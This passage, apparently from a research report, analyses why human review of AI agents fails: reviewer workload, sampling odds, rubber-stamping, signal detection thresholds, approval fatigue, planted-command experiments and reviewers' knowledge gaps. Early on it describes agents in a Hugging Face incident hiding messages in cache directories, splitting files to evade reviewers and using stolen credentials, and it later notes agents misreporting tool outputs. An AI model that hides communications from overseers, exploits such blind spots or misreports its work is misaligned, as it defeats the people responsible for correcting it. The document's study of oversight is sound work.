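This was an extreme case, and the investigators were explaining an attack rather than trying to stop one. But unlike a reviewer during the attack, they knew that something had gone wrong and roughly when, and they were examining a record that the agents had stopped adding to.

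### Harmless steps and harmful sequences

The load formula treats each action as something a reviewer can judge by itself. Some harm comes only from a combination of actions, so the formula underestimates the real workload.

Suppose a fraudster, posing as a supplier, tells the payments firm that the supplier's accounts department has a new email address. One agent updates the address, a change that is easy to reverse. A week later, a second agent writes to that address to confirm the supplier's bank details, as the firm's rules require, and enters the account number from the reply. A third agent then pays the supplier's next genuine invoice. A reviewer who checks the payment finds that the invoice, the order and the supplier's record all agree, and one who checks the change of account finds an email confirming it. To discover the fraud, a reviewer would have to connect the new account number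 with the change of email address a week earlier.

There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 actions, so nobody can look for such connections by comparing every pair. Software can help by grouping related actions. If the actions were spread evenly over 200 suppliers, grouping them by supplier would put five in each group and leave only 2,000 pairs to compare. But the grouping has to bring the relevant steps together, and these may be on different days or, as in a fraud that uses several suppliers, in different groups.

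Direct evidence on how often agents do harm in this way is hard to find. The Hugging Face incident is a partial example. Agents wrote messages by creating directories in the cache of a shared software repository, which required only permission to install software. They also split files into hundreds or thousands of entries, and a person who saw only one entry could not have told what the file contained. But other messages were readable on their own, and some later steps, such as using stolen credentials, were wrong in themselves. A reviewer who saw one of those could have recognized the problem without seeing the whole sequence.

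A long review queue delays harm along with the work if a human must approve each action before it runs (human in the loop). If the human only monitors the agent and can intervene (human on the loop), the agent can finish while its actions wait for review. Claude Code's median turn takes about 45 seconds, so an agent would be done long before a reviewer with a 20-minute queue opened its first action. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 50 agents had found the main message board and exchanged over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one.

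### Checking only some of the actions

Not every agent action needs a person's attention. In the payments firm, 990 of every 1,000 careful checks would find nothing wrong, and in many workplaces most actions are easy to undo. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its sample, agents making 9,000 calls a day make 72 irreversible ones. One reviewer can check that many carefully at 80% of capacity, so agents at a firm of that size would not take more consequential actions than reviewers can examine.

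The payments firm has already left out the trivial steps, and 1,000 consequential actions remain. Ranking them by risk would help if it put most of the wrong actions near the top. Without such a ranking, the firm's reviewer could check 90 actions a day chosen at random. On average, the sample would include 0.9 of the ten wrong actions, and a check that finds 80% of errors would catch 0.72 of them, a catch rate of 7.2%. On nearly half of all days, the reviewer would catch none. To catch half of the wrong actions by random sampling, the firm would have to check 625 actions a day, which is almost seven people's work.

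Skimming all 1,000 actions for 21.6 seconds each would stop more errors than 90 careful checks if the reviewer could recognise more than 7.2% of the errors in that time. Obvious duplicates might well make up that share of the errors, but a skimming reviewer would probably miss forged account numbers every time.

Emre Kazim, whose company sells AI governance tools, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) that no serious technology leader regards a sampled audit as real oversight of very fast systems. He gives no data, but a reviewer who checks only 7.2% of actions will indeed miss most individual errors. Sampling is more useful against errors that share a cause. Suppose all ten daily errors arise because an agent misreads one supplier's invoice format. The reviewer has a 53% chance of catching at least one on the first day and about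 95% within four days. The firm can then correct the agent and prevent the rest. After four days it may have made 40 wrong payments, which is tolerable if it can get the money back from a regular supplier.

Sampling is therefore enough when errors are reversible, common enough to appear in the sample, and similar enough that finding one helps prevent others. Much software development meets these conditions, since developers can usually undo a bad change. This may be one reason the company with thinner human review saw no jump in reverts. Sampling works less well when errors arise independently, because correcting one does not prevent the next.

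Random sampling is also a poor defence against rare, irreversible errors. If an agent sends one fraudulent transfer of £500,000 in a year, the reviewer has a 7.2% chance of stopping it, provided the firm holds sampled payments until the check is complete. Sampling is even weaker against a harmful sequence of actions. A random sample of 90 of the day's 1,000 actions has about a 0.07% chance of including all three steps of a particular sequence.

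For these cases the firm has to hold every action of the dangerous kind until someone checks it, which is practical only if there are few such actions. Twenty very large transfers a day would take 80 minutes to check, and each would clear in about five minutes on average if the reviewer checked them before anything else.

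## Why reviewers approve without examining

A reviewer who has time to check an action may still approve it without examining it. This is called rubber-stamping, and its several causes look the same in a log of approvals. People pay less attention to a request they have already seen many times. They also become reluctant to object when nearly everything they review is correct. And they may judge, sometimes rightly, that a check isn't worth the time. A rest break might help a tired reviewer, but not one who has decided that a £5 payment doesn't justify four minutes of checking.

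### When a check costs more than it saves

A check is worth making only if:

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss prevented > cost of the check

In the payments firm, 1% of actions are wrong and a careful check finds 80% of errors. If the reviewer's time costs £30 an hour, a four-minute check costs £2 and is worth making only when an error would lose the firm more than £250. Checking a £5,000 transfer saves £40 on average, while checking a £150 transfer saves only £1.20. If the agents improved to one error in 1,000 actions, the break-even loss would rise to £2,500.

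Reviewers can also choose how deeply to check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives the rule for automated pipelines that a deeper check must find enough extra errors to justify its extra cost. Suppose a 20-second skim finds 30% of the firm's errors. The skim is worth its cost for losses above about £55, but a full check is worth the extra cost only above about £370, so a sensible reviewer skims when the loss is between those amounts.

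*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker checking an AI system's drafts. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while enough errors remain to be found, so a well-informed worker stops at the same level of remaining errors however many there were at the start. Suppose that level is 1%. If the system is wrong 4% of the time, the worker catches three-quarters of the errors. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the worker catches half, and at 1% the worker doesn't check at all. In that last case, the worker's oversight is nominal by the counterfactual test, although the worker has acted reasonably.

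This reasoning depends on knowing the agent's error rate, which reviewers can learn only by checking. A reviewer who stops checking can't tell whether the agent still deserves trust, and an update can suddenly change the agent. In the *Counting the Bandages* model, believing that an agent errs half as often as it does leads to about 1.6 times as much loss as believing that it errs twice as often. Over-trust and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence or without looking for any, push people towards underestimating the error rate.

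The answer also depends on whose costs and losses go into the inequality. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the worker and the institution separately for this reason. The payments reviewer spends the four minutes checking, but the firm loses the money if an error gets through. Suppose the only consequence for a reviewer who misses a £5,000 error is an awkward conversation, which they would pay £100 to avoid. The check is then worth 80p to them and £40 to their employer, so approving without reading is sensible for the reviewer but bad for the firm. If the loss falls on someone outside the firm, such as an unpaid supplier, even the firm has too little reason to check.

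Sometimes approving without examining is right for everyone involved. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a fintech startup who had to approve a change again after an update that did not alter it. The second approval took almost no effort, and another full reading would have added very little because software had already confirmed that nothing was different.

But reviewers do not generally seem to weigh losses this neatly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%). Yet reviewing the code may not reveal a deleted file or an exposed password.

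In the survey, developers with more to lose generally reported checking less closely. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not aware of one. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and see more prompts. These are self-reports, and the developers may have had other protections in place, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people skip checks mainly where little is at stake.

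### The threshold for objecting

Even a reviewer who looks at every action has to decide how suspicious an action must seem before they refuse it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, separates that decision from the ability to tell correct actions from incorrect ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems.

The theory assumes that each action gives the reviewer an impression of suspiciousness that can be treated as a number. Correct actions average 0 and wrong ones average some higher number, with the same bell-shaped spread around each average. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). It measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong actions from correct ones, given their knowledge, their attention and the evidence they see. The reviewer refuses every action whose suspiciousness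 exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

If d′ = 2, a neutral threshold lies halfway between the averages, at 1. A reviewer using it would catch 84% of wrong actions but also refuse 16% of correct ones. If the reviewer had time to examine all of the firm's 1,000 daily actions, they would stop 8.4 of the ten errors and refuse 157 correct actions. They would make about 159 mistakes a day, compared with ten for someone who approved everything unread.

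A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible will therefore raise the threshold. If a miss counts *w* times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is:

threshold = d′ / 2 + ln(share of correct actions / (*w* × share of wrong actions)) / d′

With 1% of actions wrong and *w* = 1, this gives 1 + ln(99) / 2, or about 3.3. The reviewer now catches about 10% of errors.

| Weight of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Errors caught, of 10 | Correct actions refused, of 990 |
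|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 16 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 157 |

The reviewers in the top and bottom rows are equally alert and skilled. The top-row reviewer has only adapted to a workload in which a suspicious-looking action is usually fine. Despite their effort, they make 9.5 mistakes a day, compared with the ten they would make by approving everything.

If a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the weight exactly offsets the rarity of errors and the catch rate returns to 84%. That weighting is quite plausible for payments. If a false alarm leads to a five-minute phone call that costs £2.50, a miss needs to cost only about £250 to justify it. But the 157 calls would take 13 hours a day, so a threshold that makes sense for each payment can still be impossible to keep to.

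Inattention reduces caught errors and false alarms by the same proportion. Suppose a reviewer with a neutral threshold approves half of the actions without looking at them. The reviewer then catches 42% of errors instead of 84%, and refuses 8% of correct actions instead of 16%. Raising the threshold to 3.3, by contrast, cuts the catch rate to roughly an eighth of its neutral level but almost eliminates false alarms. This difference is another reason to count refused correct actions alongside planted errors.

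### Experiments on rare targets and long watches

These ideas come largely from research on people who search for rare things, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in X-rays. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If false alarms were as common as misses at first, the formula predicts that someone minimising their total mistakes would miss about 53% in the second case. People seem to move their threshold in the predicted direction but not as far, so the 10% catch rate in the worked example is an extreme case.

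*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while d′ showed no reliable change. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers shifted about as much as novices. The average is probably somewhat too high, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can mean that studies with weaker results went unpublished. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, so they are weak evidence about how people would review an agent that makes one serious error in 10,000 actions.

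The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues think this is because the feedback keeps confirming that nothing was there. A developer who watches one approved command after another run without trouble gets much the same feedback.

According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but rarity affected their performance more than reward did. Telling the payments reviewer that a miss counts 99 times as much may therefore move the threshold only part of the way back.

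More reviewers may not help if they all make the same adjustment. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems. In one of its experiments, individuals missed over half of the targets when only 10% of cases contained one, and pooling more people's judgements did not reduce the misses. This is because a majority vote misses a target whenever most reviewers miss it. If each of three reviewers independently catches 10% of errors, a majority will catch a given error only 2.8% of the time. Letting any one of them block an action would raise the catch rate to 27%, but any one reviewer's false alarm would then block an action too.

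A recent experiment challenges the claim that rarity causes misses without any loss of attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the group with rare targets.

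The two results may be compatible. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback on accuracy, and the meta-analysis found smaller threshold shifts without it. Their targets were also ten times as common as the firm's wrong payments. Boredom and caution about objecting probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on the task, so a reviewer who misses rare errors may not be paying full attention.

Attention also declines over time. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people watched continuously for rare signals. Their detection rate dropped steeply within the first half-hour and stayed low, an effect researchers call the vigilance decrement. It applies more directly to someone who watches an agent run than to someone who answers its approval prompts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*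 points out that signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the examiner moves on. An approval prompt also stays on the screen until the reviewer answers it, so a reviewer who misses an error could usually have looked for longer.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to approval prompts as the prompts are repeated. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for people who "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". A reviewer can have it without being tired, because approving familiar prompts can become a habit.

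Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described gradually becoming less careful, clicking through prompts they recognised, and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The paper warns that repeated approvals may therefore reflect habit or delivery pressure rather than growing trust in the agent.

Prompts can become so frequent that people turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Because the sample consists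 of complaints, it can't show how often such settings lead to damage.

Records of code review show a similar decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during that period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

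Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had learned that the agents were reliable would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. Under the cost-of-checking inequality, however, a sensible reviewer inspects less when errors become rarer. The companies behind the agents updated them during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Their data show that scrutiny declined, but finding out whether it declined too far would require planting errors for reviewers to catch.

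### The test with 1,053 programmers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the company's study of Claude Code, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, which they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a single approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

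The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, an AI classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions, and it blocked 937, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six the tester stopped a command that the classifier allowed. Neither stopped the command in 110 cases.

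About 17% of testers caught the planted dangerous command when it came early in a session, and about 5% caught it after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence available for premise 3, that reviewers pay less attention as mostly correct requests accumulate. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start, or may have been doing different tasks. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the planted command appeared.

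Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in the session, so repetition within the session can't explain most of the misses. If they had kept catching commands at their early rate, they would have caught about 17% overall instead of 13.6%. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking approve from their daily work.

One possible explanation is that the testers had little at stake. They were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the test environment. With a loss near zero, the inequality favours approving everything and finishing the task. A developer with a year's work on the machine has much more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so the results could be biased in either direction.

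Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands testers refused, so the study also leaves open whether they failed to recognise the danger or set a high threshold for objecting. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, a catch rate of 13.6% would mean a d′ of about 0.8, which is poor discrimination. If they refused only 0.1%, d′ would be about 2, the same as in the worked example. Some testers may also never have read the prompt. Prompts that give reviewers little information could lower d′ too, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line. That explanation is weaker here, since the planted commands were clearly dangerous, at least in Anthropic's judgement.

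Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing approval prompts with the classifier as Claude Code's default. It had earlier conceded that the change was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The classifier does worse on some other tests, including the independent *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which used deliberately ambiguous tasks. In a post on the announcement, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison accepted that people can't keep approving actions every few steps (Willison, 2026). He asked for more independent confirmation, though mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with human testers.

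### Higher catch rates in other experiments

People caught far more in two smaller studies with different designs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 proposals each from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. With a conventional prompt, participants stopped 45% of the unsafe proposals and refused 8% of the legitimate ones. Participants who also saw the restriction and the agent's earlier steps stopped 68% or 76% of the unsafe proposals, depending on the layout, and refused 13% or 14% of the legitimate ones. These rates imply that d′ rose from about 1.3 to between 1.6 and 1.8, so the added evidence helped people tell unsafe proposals from legitimate ones and also made them more willing to object.

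Even the 45% catch rate is more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study, although many of the violations were harder to see than an obviously dangerous command. The participants only had to review, with no coding task to finish, and half the proposals they saw were unsafe. Both differences should raise the catch rate, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. It does show that people who answer approval prompts can do better under different conditions.

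Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people from outside the software industry. In one part of the study, 34 participants allowed or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked these 59.6% of the time and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required, taking about eight seconds per action.

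Yan's results may also count some deliberate approvals as misses. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Many of them may have noticed this and thought the call was a good idea. The call accounts for nearly a third of all the overreach they approved, and without it, the share of unrequested actions that participants blocked rises to about 68%. This doubt hardly applies to Anthropic's test, since few people would want a clearly dangerous command to run.

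### What Claude Code users approve and reject

Anthropic's usage data show that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in their own work, up from the 93% the company reported in an earlier post. Anthropic sees the high rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. As with the four imaginary payments reviewers, the approval rate alone can't show whether users examined what they approved.

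Users' settings are better evidence that people avoid the prompts. An allow-rule lets the agent run a certain kind of command without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created such a rule for shell commands, which can run any program on the computer. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

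Many of these users may have judged correctly that checking a typical command isn't worth the interruption. But a broad rule applies that judgement to commands that could do very different amounts of damage. A rule that lets Python run covers both a script that draws a chart and a script that empties a customer database. The user might have wanted to examine the second script, but is no longer asked to approve it.

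Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. A plan comes once, before the work begins, and describes choices that the user probably has opinions about. Anthropic interprets the higher rejection rate as closer scrutiny.

However, a reviewer may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Someone who rejects a plan because they dislike its choice of database might still approve one that would delete their backups. Anthropic planted no errors in plans, so the 39% doesn't measure how often reviewers catch them.

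## Reviewers who lack the specialist knowledge to judge

A reviewer with plenty of time can read every line carefully and still be unable to tell a right action from a wrong one. Suppose an agent at the payments firm records a new £40,000 machine as an ordinary running cost, although accounting rules require the firm to spread the cost over the machine's working life. The invoice is genuine, the amount is right and all the relevant facts are on the screen, but a reviewer who doesn't know the rule could miss the error however long they looked.

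Wrong entries look no more suspicious to this reviewer than correct ones, so their d′, the signal detection measure of how well someone tells the two apart, is close to zero. Wherever they set their threshold, they will refuse about the same share of wrong entries as of correct ones. If they refuse 10% of 1,000 entries, ten of which are wrong, they will stop about one wrong entry and block about 99 correct ones. A bonus for catching errors might make them refuse more entries, but it wouldn't help them tell which ones are wrong.

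A firm can test for a knowledge gap by giving the reviewer unlimited time and the complete record. If the reviewer still misses errors that a specialist finds in the same record, they lack the knowledge to judge the work.

### Knowing the field, the firm and the agent

Domain knowledge is what a qualified person brings from outside, such as accounting rules, contract law or the biology of fruit flies. Local knowledge is specific to one workplace. For example, the payments reviewer may know that a cleaning company bills two sites separately, so two invoices for the same amount in one week are both correct. A visiting accountant would probably stop the second one as a duplicate.

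Reviewers also need to know how agents fail, which often differs from how colleagues fail. Mitchell and colleagues describe "tool hallucination", in which an agent invents a tool that doesn't exist, gives a real tool the wrong settings or misreports a tool's output. They cite research suggesting that training models to reason better makes this more common. A supervisor used to checking junior staff will look for swapped digits and forgotten attachments, but may not think to check whether the agent opened the purchase order it quotes.

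Knowing the work under review doesn't make up for not knowing how agents fail, or vice versa. A bookkeeper with 20 years at the firm may not know that agents misreport their own tools, and the engineer who installed the agents may know this but not recognise a machine misclassified in the accounts.

### Why agents widen the gap

People used to have trouble producing work they lacked the skills to do. A manager who knew no law had to ask a lawyer for a contract, and the lawyer judged the contract while writing it. With an agent, the manager can get a contract in minutes and becomes its reviewer by default.

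One request can also cross several fields. Suppose the firm tells an agent to "take on our new designer in Lisbon". The agent drafts a contract, decides how to handle the designer's tax and gives the designer access to client files. The firm chose its reviewer for their knowledge of accounting. If errors fall equally on law, accounting and security, and the reviewer catches 80% of the accounting errors but only 10% of the others, the overall catch rate is 33%. The oversight is nominal even though the reviewer is good at accounting. Three specialists could do better, provided one of them notices problems that span two fields, such as file access that breaches a confidentiality clause.

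People may not notice when they are working outside their own field. Mitchell and colleagues write that experts rely too much on AI, especially when the work is slightly outside their expertise. Their example, from the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, is an experienced developer using an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. Most of the code looks familiar, which probably makes it harder to see which parts work differently in the new language.

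### When checking is easier than doing

People often reply that reviewers don't need to be as skilled as the agent, because checking work is easier than doing it. This is sometimes clearly true. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 works. An invoice total is also easy to check with a calculator. In both cases, a clear rule defines the correct answer, and applying it takes little skill.

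Many tasks people give agents have no such rule. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to produce two city names. The names alone don't show whether the answer is right. To check it, a reviewer can read the log, which is about as long as a research paper, or redo the task by looking up every president's birthplace.

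A contract is even harder to judge. A reviewer can reject it after finding one bad clause, but to approve it properly they must establish that no clause is bad and that none is missing. To notice a missing clause, they have to know what a good contract would contain, which takes much the same knowledge as drafting one.

A diagnosis is hard to check because several illnesses can fit the same symptoms. A doctor who asks only whether the agent's answer fits will approve plausible mistakes, but working through the alternatives means making the diagnosis again. A design choice, such as how to structure a company's customer database, may have no single right answer, and its drawbacks may not appear until the company has grown. Experience with earlier databases helps a reviewer judge the choice, but the reviewer can't look up how it will turn out.

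### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics should be the easiest specialist work to check, because mathematicians can write some proofs in a form that a computer verifies step by step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly the work of an unreleased AI model. The episode shows that an AI system can produce specialist work faster than specialists can judge it, although it involved written output rather than actions such as payments or deletions.

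About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics. If the Lean code runs without errors, its conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions. A person can run this check without understanding the argument, and it is just as reliable for long proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page manuscript on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the function. Someone outside OpenAI had repeated the check by 10 October. A mathematician can therefore read nine lines instead of 199 pages to see what the computer has verified.

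The computer can't check whether those lines express the problem that mathematicians meant. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection as a whole. In a related release in September, OpenAI had published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, the fact that the code passed does not show that the paper's proof is correct.

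The other release concerned Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had rigorously proved the theory's existence. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI's proof establishes. If that is right, the Lean code could be flawless and still leave the prize question open, and only someone who knows the field would recognise the difference. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says that the physicists who assessed the pure Yang–Mills work mainly checked that the Lean code matched the claims stated in ordinary language.

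For the other 58% of the October results, readers had no complete formal proof to run. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research problems, OpenAI acknowledges that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. The Sociable reported that when the organisers tried those problems on AI systems, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review. The October model is newer and probably much better, so we can infer little about its error rate from that trial, but the trial does show that an AI system's confidence is poor evidence that its proof is correct.

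Few experts can judge AI-written mathematics, since only a few dozen people may fully understand a result in one branch of the field. Major results typically need months or years of review, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Poor writing makes review take longer. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

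Some results also depend on others. The claimed solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same collection. If each of the three had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have a 73% chance of holding. An expert on Hilbert's problem might not be able to check the other two results.

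Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Finding the problems took specialists, but accounts differ on who they were. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery to OpenAI's internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

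The three withdrawals reflect only the errors that someone has found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. At the end of November, Infobae still reported formal proofs for about 42% of the collection, so most of it depended on expert readers.

### What biologists could and couldn't oversee

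Passi and Singh followed biologists and computer scientists doing this kind of review in a computational biology laboratory. The specialists were testing whether agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could do ordinary research tasks acceptably. They ran the agents on prepared tasks and then studied the outputs and logs, rather than watching the agents work.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's final numbers fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its procedure, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group.

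The numbers came out right by luck. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". If five flies move at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres per second, the mean is 10, and an agent that happens to use only the middle fly also reports 10. If it uses the slowest fly in the next batch, its result will be wrong. A scientist who compares only the final number with the expected one will approve this method, however much biology they know. The team found the fault because it examined the procedure and knew what a proper one looked like.

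Anyone who knew flies could quickly spot some errors. Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo began by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He also liked a simple rule that labelled the leg as on the ground below 20 millimetres per second and swinging above that speed, because he could see on the graph whether it made sense. A trained classifier might have been equally valid, but he could not have inspected it so easily.

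The same plots would not have shown him a shift of one frame. The programming language Python numbers the frames of a video from zero, while MATLAB, another language, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting the numbers, every label ends up on the neighbouring frame. The code still runs without errors, the legs still alternate and the curve still looks plausible. Even an expert fly biologist who had never programmed would have no reason to suspect this error, because a reviewer would have to know that the numbering differs, that this analysis uses both languages and that an agent might forget the adjustment.

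The team also argued about how much method to put into the instructions. With detailed instructions, the agent had less room to choose a bad method, but the scientists had to supply much of the solution themselves. With sparse instructions, the agent made its own assumptions, which then needed checking. Neither option works well for a user without the expertise, who can't write detailed instructions or judge what the agent does with sparse ones.

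These cases come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh don't report how many errors the team found or missed. The researchers' job was to evaluate agents, and they had time to study individual runs. A biologist who only wanted the result might have accepted the fly numbers.

### Experts miss errors too

Specialists are generally better than beginners at rejecting wrong advice from AI, but they can still be misled. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of cases right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got about 20% right, the moderately experienced about 25% and the very experienced about 45%.

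Doctors also did worse when a chatbot gave them bad advice in a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, worked through six cases. One group saw only correct recommendations, and the other saw deliberate errors in three of the six. Diagnostic scores averaged about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the second group scored about 23 percentage points lower on those cases. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the doctors' expertise protected them.

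The fourth premise of the argument set out earlier would be false if people without specialist training caught as many errors as specialists do, and these results make that unlikely. They also show that a firm can't solve the problem just by hiring an expert, because part of the failure comes from trusting the suggestion.

Sometimes the agent knows more than the reviewer. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that human experts answer about 65% of GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, correctly, while the leading AI model answers about 94% correctly, though it cautions that the comparison is imperfect. Suppose a reviewer and an agent with these scores answer independently. When exactly one of them is right, it is the agent 89% of the time. A reviewer who overrode the agent at every disagreement would lower accuracy from about 94% to about 65%.

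An expert may still spot a faulty step in a solution they could never have found, because reviewing an argument is a different task from answering alone. But an expert who knows they are usually the one who is wrong in a disagreement will need strong evidence before they object.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

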